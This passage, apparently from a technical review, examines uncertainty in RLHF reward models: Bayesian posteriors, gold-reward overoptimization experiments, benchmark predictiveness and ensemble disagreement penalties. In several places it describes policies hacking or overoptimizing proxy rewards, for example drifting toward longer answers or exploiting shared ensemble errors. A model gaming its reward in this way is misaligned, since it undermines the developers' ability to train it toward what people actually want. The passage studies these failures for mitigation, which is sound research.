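Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) made the comparison for small networks in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a surface defined by the posterior density. HMC gives the particle a random push, follows it for many small steps and, if an accuracy check succeeds, records its new position as a sample. Each step requires the gradient of the loss on the whole training set. For a 20-layer network that classified CIFAR-10 photographs, one sample took about 70,000 steps. Three runs on 512 of Google's TPU chips together took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data, whereas developers often train a reward model for a single pass.

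Even runs this long may all have missed the region that holds most of the posterior's mass. Izmailov and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing the runs with one another. For 91% of the predicted class probabilities, pooling the runs added little to the variance within each run. But some weights differed greatly from run to run.

The team then tested several methods on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and on copies with 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur. In the table, agreement is the share of corrupted images that a method assigned to the same class as HMC did. HMC's own figure comes from comparing one run with the others.

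| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Agreement with HMC, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 86.0% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Variational method | 86.5% | 75.4% | 75.5% |
| Langevin sampler | 89.3% | 78.8% | 78.0% |

The near-exact posterior was the most accurate on ordinary images, but on corrupted images it was no more accurate than a single network and six points less accurate than the ensemble. Langevin samplers are related to HMC but need less computation, and they take noisy steps based on small batches of data. The team tested four samplers of this family, and the two that agreed most with HMC were the least accurate on corrupted images.

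On ordinary images too, HMC was less well calibrated than the ensemble and the variational method, and it was somewhat underconfident. However, its confidence separated CIFAR-10 images from pictures of house numbers slightly better than the ensemble's did, with an AUROC of 88% against 85%. So a posterior can be fairly good at flagging unfamiliar inputs and still predict badly on them.

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) traces the bad predictions to weights that the training data leave undetermined. In a standard set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, which the network receives as zero. The weights attached to those pixels never affect the training loss, so their posterior is the same as their prior. Ordinary training with weight decay shrinks them to zero, so the network ignores the corners. A sample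 from the posterior gives them random values, which add noise to every later layer if a test image has bright corners. The same happens with any combination of inputs that is always zero in training. On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, a near-exact posterior had 44% accuracy, compared with 69% for an ordinary network, although the posterior had been more than five points better on clean images.

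A reward model has such undetermined weights too. In the last-layer example above, the weight on a feature that never varied within a training pair kept its prior standard deviation. Because that model is linear, the weight averages out to zero, so it widens the interval around $\Delta$ without moving its centre. In a full network, the noise passes through nonlinear layers and can move the centre as well. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging* proposes a prior with low variance in directions that the training inputs never take, which made the networks more robust. This prior could have a drawback for a reward model, since by the last-layer formula a small prior variance also means little stated uncertainty about features that never varied within a training pair.

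Closeness to the posterior and calibration under shift are therefore different goals. An exact posterior gives correct probabilities on average if the true function is a random draw from the prior. Researchers mostly choose Gaussian priors on weights for convenience, and such a prior may describe human preferences worst in the directions where no data can correct it. The HMC experiments used small networks and mostly images, so we can't infer from them how large this effect is in reward models. They are still a good reason to test uncertainty against outcomes, such as new human choices, errors in the reward, or the gold reward of a policy optimized against the model.

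### Predicting new human choices

The simplest test uses comparisons that the developer kept out of training. Let $\bar p_i$ be the probability that the model, averaged over its posterior, gave to the choice the rater actually made in pair $i$. The held-out loss is

$$-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log \bar p_i.$$

Suppose raters prefer one response 80% of the time. A model that predicts 80% has an average loss of 0.50 on such pairs. Predicting 95% raises the loss to 0.64, and predicting 50% raises it to 0.69. The true frequency always gives the lowest expected loss, so a model can't reduce its expected loss by overstating or understating its confidence. The expected calibration error measures only whether the probabilities match the frequencies. The held-out loss also falls when a model distinguishes easy pairs from hard ones, so the two measures should be used together.

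LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, measured accuracy and calibration error under distribution shift. They took a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project and human comparisons of English summaries, then machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. They computed the expected calibration error from ten bins, using the model's confidence in the response it scored higher.

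| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

The model was poorly calibrated even in English. Translating the responses made both accuracy and calibration clearly worse, while translating only the prompts lowered accuracy by two points and reduced the calibration error. LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced random words in the summaries. As they damaged the summaries more, accuracy fell first and confidence only later, so the model was most overconfident on mildly damaged text. On nearly random text, confidence also dropped sharply and calibration became better than on the original English, but this result means little because it's unclear whether the human labels still apply. The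 results on mildly damaged text are probably more relevant to optimization, since a policy trained to maximize reward will usually write slightly odd responses long before it writes random words.

The study covers one older reward model and none of the four uncertainty methods, and machine translation may itself change which of two summaries is better. The study also used the quantity $-\log(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})$ to detect shifted pairs. This separated fully translated pairs from English ones with an AUROC of 77%, but only 63% when the prompts alone were in another language. Adding the arbitrary constant $C(x)$ to both rewards changes this quantity, so it depends partly on a constant that the comparisons do not determine.

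Held-out choices can show whether preference probabilities are right on a given kind of text, if someone has collected labels for that text, but not whether the variance of the reward is right. The five-member ensemble in the earlier example predicted a win with probability 0.86, and a single model with a reward difference of 1.79 and no variance would predict the same. Single choices on such pairs can't distinguish the two, however many are collected, although only the ensemble's variance indicates that more data would help.

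### Comparing the variance with the error

A second test asks whether the variance is larger where the error is larger. It needs a reference value $\Delta_i^*$ for the true difference in reward, which in practice usually comes from a gold model. For each test pair, one computes the squared error and correlates it with the stated variance:

$$\rho = \operatorname{corr}\!\big(v_i,\ (\bar\Delta_i - \Delta_i^*)^2\big).$$

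A correlation near zero means that the variance doesn't help to find the errors. It is less obvious what a good value would be, because even perfect variances don't give a correlation of 1. Suppose every $v_i$ is exactly right and the errors are Gaussian. Each squared error is then $v_i z_i^2$, where $z_i$ is a standard normal draw, and the luck in $z_i^2$ is large. If $c$ is the standard deviation of the variances divided by their mean, a short calculation gives

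$$\rho = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2+3c^2}}.$$

With $c = 0.5$ the correlation is 0.30, with $c = 1$ it is 0.45, and it cannot exceed $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$. So a measured correlation of 0.3 may come from a perfectly calibrated model whose variances are similar, or from a poor one whose variances differ a lot. Comparing variance with squared error bin by bin, as described earlier, averages out most of the noise in individual squared errors. It also checks the size of the variances, which the correlation does not measure.

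Without a gold model, one can replace the squared error with whether the model picked the response that the rater preferred. This measure includes aleatoric uncertainty. Even a model that predicts both rewards exactly will be wrong on 45% of the pairs where it gives its chosen response a 55% probability of being preferred. If the variance is high on close pairs, it will correlate with mistakes even when it carries no information beyond the predicted probability. One way to control for this is to compare high-variance and low-variance pairs that have about the same predicted probability.

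The choice of test pairs also affects the result, because averages can hide a failure on a small subset. *CriticHack* (2026) found such a failure in a reward model that scored images of a robot's behaviour, and optimization made the affected subset more common. The variance may therefore correlate well with error over random responses but miss the errors that optimization selects.

### Gold-reward experiments

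Gao and colleagues set the pattern for gold-reward experiments. Their 6-billion-parameter gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response it scored higher as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and recorded the proxy and gold scores as the policy moved away from its starting point.

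Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in gold reward followed two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive and differ between the methods and the proxies. $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it bends down. The KL divergence for best-of-n is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so keeping the best of 100 responses corresponds to about 3.6 nats (the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms). The gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. If the peak is at $n = 100$, the gain is not fully lost until around five million samples. With reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The team chose the best-of-n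 curve from data up to $n = 1000$, and it then predicted the gold reward up to $n = 60{,}000$, or 10 nats.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size hardly improved on chance. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same held-out loss would withstand optimization equally well, regardless of size or amount of data, and found weak evidence for this. That would be convenient, because held-out loss is far easier to measure than how well a proxy withstands optimization.

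Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold gain from best-of-n grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost as well, but growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse. The pattern also held with noisy labels, a third of which contradicted the gold scores.

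A step in one of their proofs makes precise the earlier point that an exact posterior corrects for selection. If the proxy reward is the exact posterior mean under a correct prior, then for every policy that uses only the comparisons and the prompt, expected gold reward equals expected proxy reward, however hard the policy optimizes. On a common scale, a gap between the two curves therefore measures how far the proxy falls short of a correct posterior mean at that level of optimization pressure. Labels that always favour the higher gold score make a proxy more certain than the gold model, so Gao and colleagues rescaled each proxy's scores afterwards to match the gold model's probabilities.

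*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that experimenters generally make the gold model much larger than the proxy, to mimic how human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. But because the gold model is also a network, it and a proxy from the same family may share errors that humans wouldn't make, and the experiment then counts those errors as correct. Gao and colleagues name this correlation as a reason their results may not transfer to real preferences. They also point out that the setup omits any gap between what raters choose and what they actually want.

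Most experiments with gold reward models report only average scores, which don't show where proxy and gold rewards differ on the highest-scoring responses. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) therefore compares the full distributions of proxy and gold rewards, after standardizing them so that reward functions that rank policies the same way are treated as equal.

### Why a gold experiment can't measure the size of the variance

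To test an uncertainty estimate with a gold reward, experimenters usually build it into the score. A common rule picks the response with the highest value of

$$s(y) = \bar r(x,y) - \lambda\, v(x,y),$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean reward, $v$ its variance and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty. If the penalized choice has a higher gold reward than the unpenalized one, the variance seems to be useful.

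Suppose response A has a mean of 3.0 and a variance of 1.0, and response B has a mean of 2.8 and a variance of 0.4. With $\lambda = 0.5$, their penalized scores are 2.5 and 2.6, so the rule picks B. Multiplying both variances by ten and dividing $\lambda$ by ten leaves the penalties unchanged, so the rule still picks B. If both responses had the same variance, whether 0.01 or 100, the penalty would lower both scores equally and the rule would pick A, as it would with no penalty.

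Replacing $v$ with $a\,v + b(x)$ and $\lambda$ with $\lambda/a$ leaves the choice for every prompt unchanged, for any positive $a$ and any function $b$ of the prompt. The same holds for reinforcement learning, where $b(x)$ changes the expected reward of every policy by the same amount. Experimenters normally try several values of $\lambda$ and keep a good one, so the comparison doesn't depend on the scale of $v$. A method whose variances are all a hundred times too small can therefore have the same gold curve as a calibrated one.

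The penalized experiment tests relative uncertainty, meaning whether the variance is higher for candidates whose predicted reward is too high. It can still detect variances that are too small only on unusual responses, an error that multiplying every variance by the same constant cannot correct. Ensemble penalties have reduced overoptimization in several experiments, but part of the gain may come from $\bar r$, since averaging several models can give a better proxy than using one. Only a comparison with the same average at $\lambda = 0$ isolates the contribution of the variance.

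One could also use a gold model to check the absolute size of the stated uncertainty. After putting the two models on a common scale, one would count how often the gold difference falls within the stated interval, separately for random responses and for those that best-of-n selects at each $n$. A drop in coverage from 95% on the random responses to 60% on the selected ones, for example, would show how much calibration worsens under optimization.

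### Whether benchmark scores predict overoptimization

Gold experiments and full training runs are expensive. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the cost of a full run prohibitive and predicts its outcome from cheaper tasks instead. Most developers rely on benchmarks such as RewardBench, which measure how often a reward model ranks the better response first. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive link between this accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy, which suggests that accuracy doesn't predict overoptimization well enough to replace the other tests.

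Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, looked for the reason in the benchmarks' design. They worked with school mathematics, with answer correctness as the true reward. For 14 public reward models, they fitted the best-of-n curve of Gao and colleagues to both the proxy and the true reward. They measured overoptimization as the area between the two curves divided by the area under the true-reward curve. They then scored the same models on 16 versions of a benchmark. The table gives the share of variation in overoptimization ($r^2$) that four of these versions explained for one of the two policies.

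| Correct response | Incorrect responses | $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Human solution | One from GPT-4 before RLHF | 0.03 |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One from GPT-4 before RLHF | 0.18 |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

RewardBench uses the first version for mathematics. Its human solutions average 219 tokens and the rewritten ones 407, so a reward model can distinguish them by length or style without checking the mathematics. Wrong answers from many models make this harder and are closer to the answers a reward model scores in use. The 0.94 is probably somewhat too high, because it comes from picking the best of 16 designs on only 14 reward models, but the gap between 0.03 and 0.94 is far too large to be due to chance. Kim and colleagues warn against designing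 benchmarks to maximize this number. One version that explained about 90% of the variation in overoptimization explained 74% of the variation in results after reinforcement learning, while another explained over 83% of the variation in those results.

Later studies also find that the answer depends on the benchmark and the form of optimization. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report in *RewardBench 2* that scores on their harder successor to RewardBench correlate strongly with best-of-n results. The scores predict results after reinforcement learning less well, because a high-scoring reward model can do badly if it comes from a different model family than the policy. The benchmark also includes a small test related to calibration. It uses questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks whether the spread of scores among correct answers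 is smaller than their lead over the wrong ones.

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models. Accuracy on one multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while accuracy on another explained more than 60%. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, RewardBench scores were useful overall, but a reward model's vulnerability to hacking mattered more. A 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to push the policy towards longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out reasons before they judge. On one benchmark, accuracy alone correlated at 0.37 with results after training, while a score that also checked the reasons correlated at 0.95. The models' accuracies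 all fell between 73% and 76%, a range too narrow for accuracy to predict much.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain why even a perfect count of a reward model's errors would not perfectly predict the results of reinforcement learning. During training, a response generally gains probability only if its proxy reward is above the policy's current average. An error that leaves a bad response below this average usually does no harm, and neither does an error on a response that the policy almost never writes. Some errors help, because scoring a common but mediocre response too low can stop the policy from settling on it before it finds a better one.

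In one experiment, four language models were each trained with 13 reward models, and another reward model served as the gold standard. Ranking accuracy had a rank correlation below 0.4 with the gain in gold reward, and in some settings the correlation was negative. Ignoring errors that are harmless according to the theory usually raised the correlation, but not above 0.4. The same reasoning applies to tests of uncertainty. A correlation between error and variance over all responses gives equal weight to errors that will never affect the policy. A more informative test would use responses that the policy generates and that the proxy scores above average.

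## Ensemble variance compared with actual error

Disagreement within an ensemble helps to find mistakes only if it is larger where predictions are further from the truth. Gleave and Irving (2022) tested this in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* and found that disagreement was only weakly related to error, even though their models predicted human choices with roughly the right confidence overall.

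### The ensembles and their data

The backbones were small language models from DeepMind's Gopher family, with 117 million, 417 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble member started as a copy of the same backbone with its own randomly initialized output layer, and training updated all of its parameters. To make the members differ more, Gleave and Irving randomly gave each training pair a weight of 0 or 2, separately for each member. Each member therefore trained on about half the pairs, each counted twice. The ensembles had between 3 and 42 members.

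The data were human comparisons of machine-written summaries, which Stiennon and colleagues had collected for an earlier study. The training set had 92,858 pairs of Reddit post summaries, and the test set had 50,719. The shifted test set had 2,284 pairs of news article summaries. The shift was mild. The 417-million-parameter model agreed with raters on 61.8% of the Reddit pairs and 61.4% of the news pairs, and the largest model did slightly better on the news pairs than on the Reddit pairs. So we can learn little from the experiment about the strange responses that heavy optimization can produce.

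To check calibration, Gleave and Irving sorted the predictions into ten bins by the probability of the more likely choice and plotted how often raters made that choice. The curves were close to the diagonal, and closer with larger backbones and more training data. The paper reports only these curves, not an expected calibration error. Good calibration is also a modest achievement at such low accuracy, since a model that was right 62% of the time and always assigned its choice a probability of 62% would match the diagonal too.

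### Measuring error against an oracle

Single votes do not reveal the true preference probabilities, so Gleave and Irving trained one reward model, which they called the oracle, on the full human dataset and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained new ensembles on part of the data, with labels drawn at random from the oracle's probabilities. If the oracle gave a summary a 70% chance of winning, the label favoured it with 70% probability.

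Gleave and Irving measured the error on each test pair as the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's, and estimated epistemic uncertainty as the variance of the predicted probability across members. The rank correlation between error and estimated uncertainty ranged from 0.25 with 3 members to 0.36 with 42. They obtained the highest value on the news articles, so the mild shift did not eliminate the correlation.

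If disagreement and error are roughly jointly normal after rescaling, a rank correlation of 0.36 means that, of two randomly chosen pairs, the one with more disagreement also has the larger error about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

This is weak error detection, but it doesn't prove that the variances were wrong. Even perfect variances give a correlation well below 1. For example, if the errors are Gaussian and the variances are exactly right and log-normally distributed, with about two-thirds of them within a factor of two of the median, the rank correlation is only about 0.34.

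Part of the correlation may also come from the predicted probability alone. Suppose that on every pair the members' reward differences are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, and their average is off by 0.5. The disagreement about rewards then carries no information about the error. But the logistic function is flatter at large reward differences, so the variance in probability and the KL error are both smaller there. A pair with an average reward difference of 0 has more than four times the variance in probability and roughly twice the KL error of a pair with an average difference of 2. Comparing only pairs with similar predicted probabilities would remove this effect.

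### How good calibration can hide poor error detection

Suppose two ensembles both give the first response a 70% chance of winning in each of four comparisons. The true probability is the share of a large group of raters who would prefer that response. The last two columns show the standard deviation of the predicted probability across each ensemble's members.

| Comparison | Predicted | True | Error | Disagreement, ensemble 1 | Disagreement, ensemble 2 |
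|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The true probabilities average 0.70, so both ensembles have an expected calibration error of zero. If a developer uses ensemble 2 to pick the two comparisons with the most disagreement, they find both errors. If they use ensemble 1, they check C and D and find one error, the same number they would find on average by choosing two comparisons at random.

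The predicted probability fixes the total variance of a rater's choice at 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The ensembles differ only in how they divide this variance into epistemic and aleatoric parts. On comparison A, the epistemic part is 0.0025 in ensemble 1 and 0.04 in ensemble 2. A calibration curve depends only on the total variance, so it can't show which division is better.

Irving gave the same explanation of the 2022 result in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022), saying that the models were calibrated for total uncertainty but the ensemble had failed to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. This does little harm for some purposes. Irving's example was GopherCite, a DeepMind system that used a reward model to decide when to decline a question. Skipping a third of the questions in one set raised its success rate from 67% to 80%, without any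 separate estimate of epistemic uncertainty. But the separation matters for deciding which labels to buy, because more labels will not remove uncertainty caused by disagreement among raters.

Gleave and Irving found similar evidence in a trial of active learning, in which a model's predictions are used to select its training pairs. They used a 417-million-parameter model to select 4,096 pairs for labelling, each from 16 random candidates. Selecting the pair with the highest variance across ensemble members did not significantly beat selecting at random, and neither did selecting the pair with a predicted probability closest to 50% or following the preferences of one randomly chosen member.

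This is weaker evidence about the variance than the oracle test. If all the pairs are about equally informative, no selection rule can do much better than picking pairs at random, however good the uncertainty estimate. Christiano and colleagues found that a similar rule saved labels in about three quarters of their simulated-robot and Atari tasks, so the rule itself can work.

### Label noise, ensemble size and diversity

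Random variation in human votes would weaken the correlation if each error were calculated from a single vote. The oracle test avoids this by comparing one probability with another. The training labels are still noisy, though, and ensemble members that learn from the same noisy labels can make the same mistakes. Resampling the data should reduce this problem, as in the earlier linear example, where an ensemble without added noise understated its uncertainty. But in the experiment resampling raised the correlation only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant, so label noise doesn't look like the main cause.

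Like a gold model, the oracle may share errors with the ensemble, and the test doesn't count these. The correlation between ensemble variance and errors about real human preferences may therefore be lower than 0.36.

The correlation rose with the number of members, and Gleave and Irving extrapolate that thousands might be enough. This seems optimistic. If the members' predictions are normally distributed, a variance estimated from $K$ members has a relative standard error of

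$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{K-1}},$$

which is 100% for 3 members and 22% for 42. Reducing this noise probably accounts for much of the improvement, but at 42 members there isn't much noise left to remove. An infinite ensemble would reveal the exact spread of the reward models that this training procedure produces, and that spread need not match their error.

Gleave and Irving themselves suspect a lack of diversity. All members start from the same pretrained weights and stay fairly close to them, so they may share many mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the consequences. Write each member's error as $c + u_k$, where $c$ is common to all members and the $u_k$ are independent of $c$ and of one another. Then

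$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{error of the average}) = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{K}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{sample variance across members}] = \operatorname{Var}(u).$$

Averaging 42 members reduces the variance of their individual errors, $\operatorname{Var}(u)$, to 1/42 of its original value. Disagreement between members therefore measures error that averaging has mostly removed, and doesn't measure the shared error $c$ at all. It can still correlate with the remaining error if shared and individual errors tend to be large on the same inputs, as they might be on unfamiliar text.

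Afrin and Shihab also prove that one cannot determine $c$ from the scores alone. If a response's true quality were one point lower and every member's error one point higher, all the scores would be the same. Finding an error shared by every member requires outside evidence, such as human labels or answers that a program can check.

In the AXRP interview, Irving said he thought the shared starting model was part of the explanation, but he was not confident that it was the only cause. The 2022 experiment can't settle this because the members of every ensemble shared a backbone. Eisenstein and colleagues later investigated the hypothesis using reward models pretrained from different random seeds. Gleave and Irving also acknowledge that the choice of task may matter, since they tested only summaries.

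### Evidence from newer models

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 examine newer ensembles, but none reports how closely variance follows error across pairs. *RewardUQ* comes closest to replicating the calibration result. It tested ensembles of 20 small output networks and ensembles of 8 LoRA adapters on Qwen3 language models of various sizes and on Skywork reward models derived from them. On the RewardBench pairs, the expected calibration error was mostly below 0.10, so calibration was again reasonable on average.

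*RewardUQ* also measures whether confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones. One version of its score is the share of right predictions that are confident minus the share of wrong predictions that are confident. If 40 of 100 right predictions and 2 of 10 wrong ones are confident, the score is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2.

A positive score doesn't show that the variance is informative, because whether the two reward intervals overlap depends on the gap between the rewards as well as on their widths. Even if every interval had the same width, correct predictions would probably be confident more often than wrong ones, because they tend to have larger gaps. Larger models brought diminishing returns on the study's main ranking score, which *RewardUQ* attributes to their overconfidence.

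In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) built the ten reward models behind the earlier table of disagreement on RewardBench. They partly trained one model based on Google's Gemma-2B, froze everything below its output layer, and then trained ten output layers side by side. The paper takes the models' disagreement as evidence of real uncertainty but does not check whether the variance is higher where the rewards are wrong. Some of the disagreement may instead be left over from the layers' random starting weights after incomplete training, since linear layers on fixed features normally converge to one solution.

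Afrin and Shihab measured shared error in an ensemble of four public reward models: two based on DeBERTa, one on Gemma-2B and one on Mistral-7B. A further reward model from the Llama family stood in for true quality. Averaging the four reduced the error variance only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent models would. For errors of equal size with an average correlation of $\rho$, the equivalent number of independent models is

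$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}.$$

With $K = 4$ and $K_{\text{eff}} = 1.5$, the correlation $\rho$ is about 0.56. If additional models were equally correlated, even an infinite ensemble would be equivalent to only about 1.8 independent models. These four models came from three families, so a shared backbone can't explain all of the correlation. This supports Irving's doubt that the starting model was the only cause.

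However, the reference model's mistakes exaggerate the correlation, because they enter the measured error of all four models in the same way. Afrin and Shihab compared two candidate references, one from the Llama family and one from the Mistral family, and found that their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On those open-ended prompts, a response that looks overrated when judged against one reference may look underrated against the other. A new test of variance against error would be most convincing on tasks with checkable answers, or with many human votes per pair.

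Afrin and Shihab also ran a small pilot that used disagreement to select prompts for training a policy. Over three training runs, the resulting policies scored 0.023 higher on average than policies trained on randomly selected prompts, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.023 to 0.069. This estimate is too imprecise to confirm or overturn the 2022 active-learning result.

It is therefore unclear whether the correlation is as weak in current reward models. Greater size might help, since the correlation rose modestly with model size in Gleave and Irving's experiment, where the largest model had 1.3 billion parameters. But some newer ensembles start from a backbone that is already a reward model. The Skywork backbones in *RewardUQ*, for example, had been trained on about 26 million comparisons before the ensemble members were added. Members built on such a backbone share its pretraining and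 can also inherit its mistakes about human preferences, which their disagreement would not reveal.

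## Penalizing ensemble disagreement during optimization

Ensemble disagreement can predict error poorly across all responses and still be useful in optimization, because a penalty on disagreement only has to lower the scores of overrated responses by more than those of the good responses they compete with. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar, Kirk and Krueger tested such a penalty with ensembles of five reward models and saw much less overoptimization than with a single reward model. However, part of the improvement came from averaging the five scores, which involves no estimate of uncertainty.

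### Mean, worst-case and variance-penalized scoring

Suppose $K$ reward models give a response the scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$, with average $\bar r$ and sample variance $v$. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining them into one score:

$$s_{\text{mean}} = \bar r, \qquad s_{\text{worst}} = \min_k r_k, \qquad s_{\text{var}} = \bar r - \lambda v.$$

Mean scoring ignores disagreement among ensemble members. Worst-case scoring gives a response a high score only if every member rates it highly. Variance-penalized scoring is the rule described earlier for the gold-reward experiments.

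Suppose five members give response A the scores 3, 3, 3, 3 and −1, and response B the scores 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.6. The sample variances are 3.2 and 0.005.

| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.20 | 1.50 | A |
| Worst case | −1.00 | 1.40 | B |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.1 | 1.88 | 1.50 | A |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.50 | B |

The choice switches at a $\lambda$ of about 0.22. (Coste and colleagues divide by $K$ instead of $K-1$ to compute the variance, so for five members their $\lambda$ of 0.5 corresponds to 0.4 here.) B is the better choice if the fifth member's score reflects a real fault that the other four scores miss, but if the fifth member is wrong, the cautious rules reject a good response. A third response that all five members wrongly score at 4 has no variance, so it gets a 4 under every rule and beats both A and B.

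Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. Imagine an adversary who can shift probability towards the lower scores, but pays a cost of $\beta$ for every nat of KL divergence from the ensemble's own distribution. The lowest expected score the adversary can reach, with the cost included, is

$$-\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

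The result approaches the mean as $\beta$ grows, because the penalty outweighs the benefit of any shift, and approaches the lowest score as $\beta$ nears zero, because shifts are barely penalized. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula equals $\bar r - v/(2\beta)$, which is variance-penalized scoring with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

Response A's scores are far from normally distributed. With $\beta = 1$, the formula gives A a score of 0.54, close to the 0.60 in the table. With $\beta = 0.2$, it gives −0.68, while the corresponding variance penalty ($\lambda = 2.5$) gives −5.8, far below any member's score. A large $\lambda$ can therefore penalize a response for a single dissenting member much more than worst-case scoring does.

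Hahami and colleagues propose setting $\beta$ to the coefficient of the KL penalty by default, so that developers would not have to tune $\lambda$. Coste and colleagues often used a KL coefficient of 0.01, which would make $\lambda$ 50, but they used $\lambda$ values of 0.1 and 0.5. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that $\beta$ and the KL coefficient need not be equal, and suggest that a freely tuned $\lambda$ may be compensating for badly calibrated variances.

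Worst-case scoring has no $\lambda$, but it becomes more severe as the number of members grows. For normally distributed scores, the lowest of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of five 1.16, and the lowest of ten 1.54. Eisenstein and colleagues pointed out that the minimum is meaningless when the members' arbitrary constants differ.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) offers one remedy, applying the worst-case rule to policies trained directly on comparisons. Each policy in the ensemble implies a reward through the log-ratio of its probabilities to the starting model's. The method removes the constant by subtracting from each reward its average over responses to the same prompt that lie outside that policy's training data, then takes the minimum.

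### The 2023 experiment

Coste and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' gold-reward design, but with open models. Their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for simulating human feedback. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and the proxies were smaller Pythia models with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The gold model labelled pairs of the policy's responses to 46,000 instructions. The disagreement rate among human raters is often about 25%, so the team also ran the experiments with 25% of the labels flipped.

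The five members of each ensemble trained on the same data with the same settings, differing only in the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. For best-of-n, the team drew up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, the maximum corresponding to a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring the responses took about 700 GPU-hours. For reinforcement learning, the team used 3,000 steps of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. The baseline was the average result of optimizing against each of the five members alone.

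In best-of-n with the 44-million-parameter proxies and clean labels, all three rules avoided overoptimization and ended with a gold reward about 30% above the baseline. With noisy labels, the improvement was about 75%, and only mean scoring overoptimized. These percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on the gold reward's arbitrary zero point.

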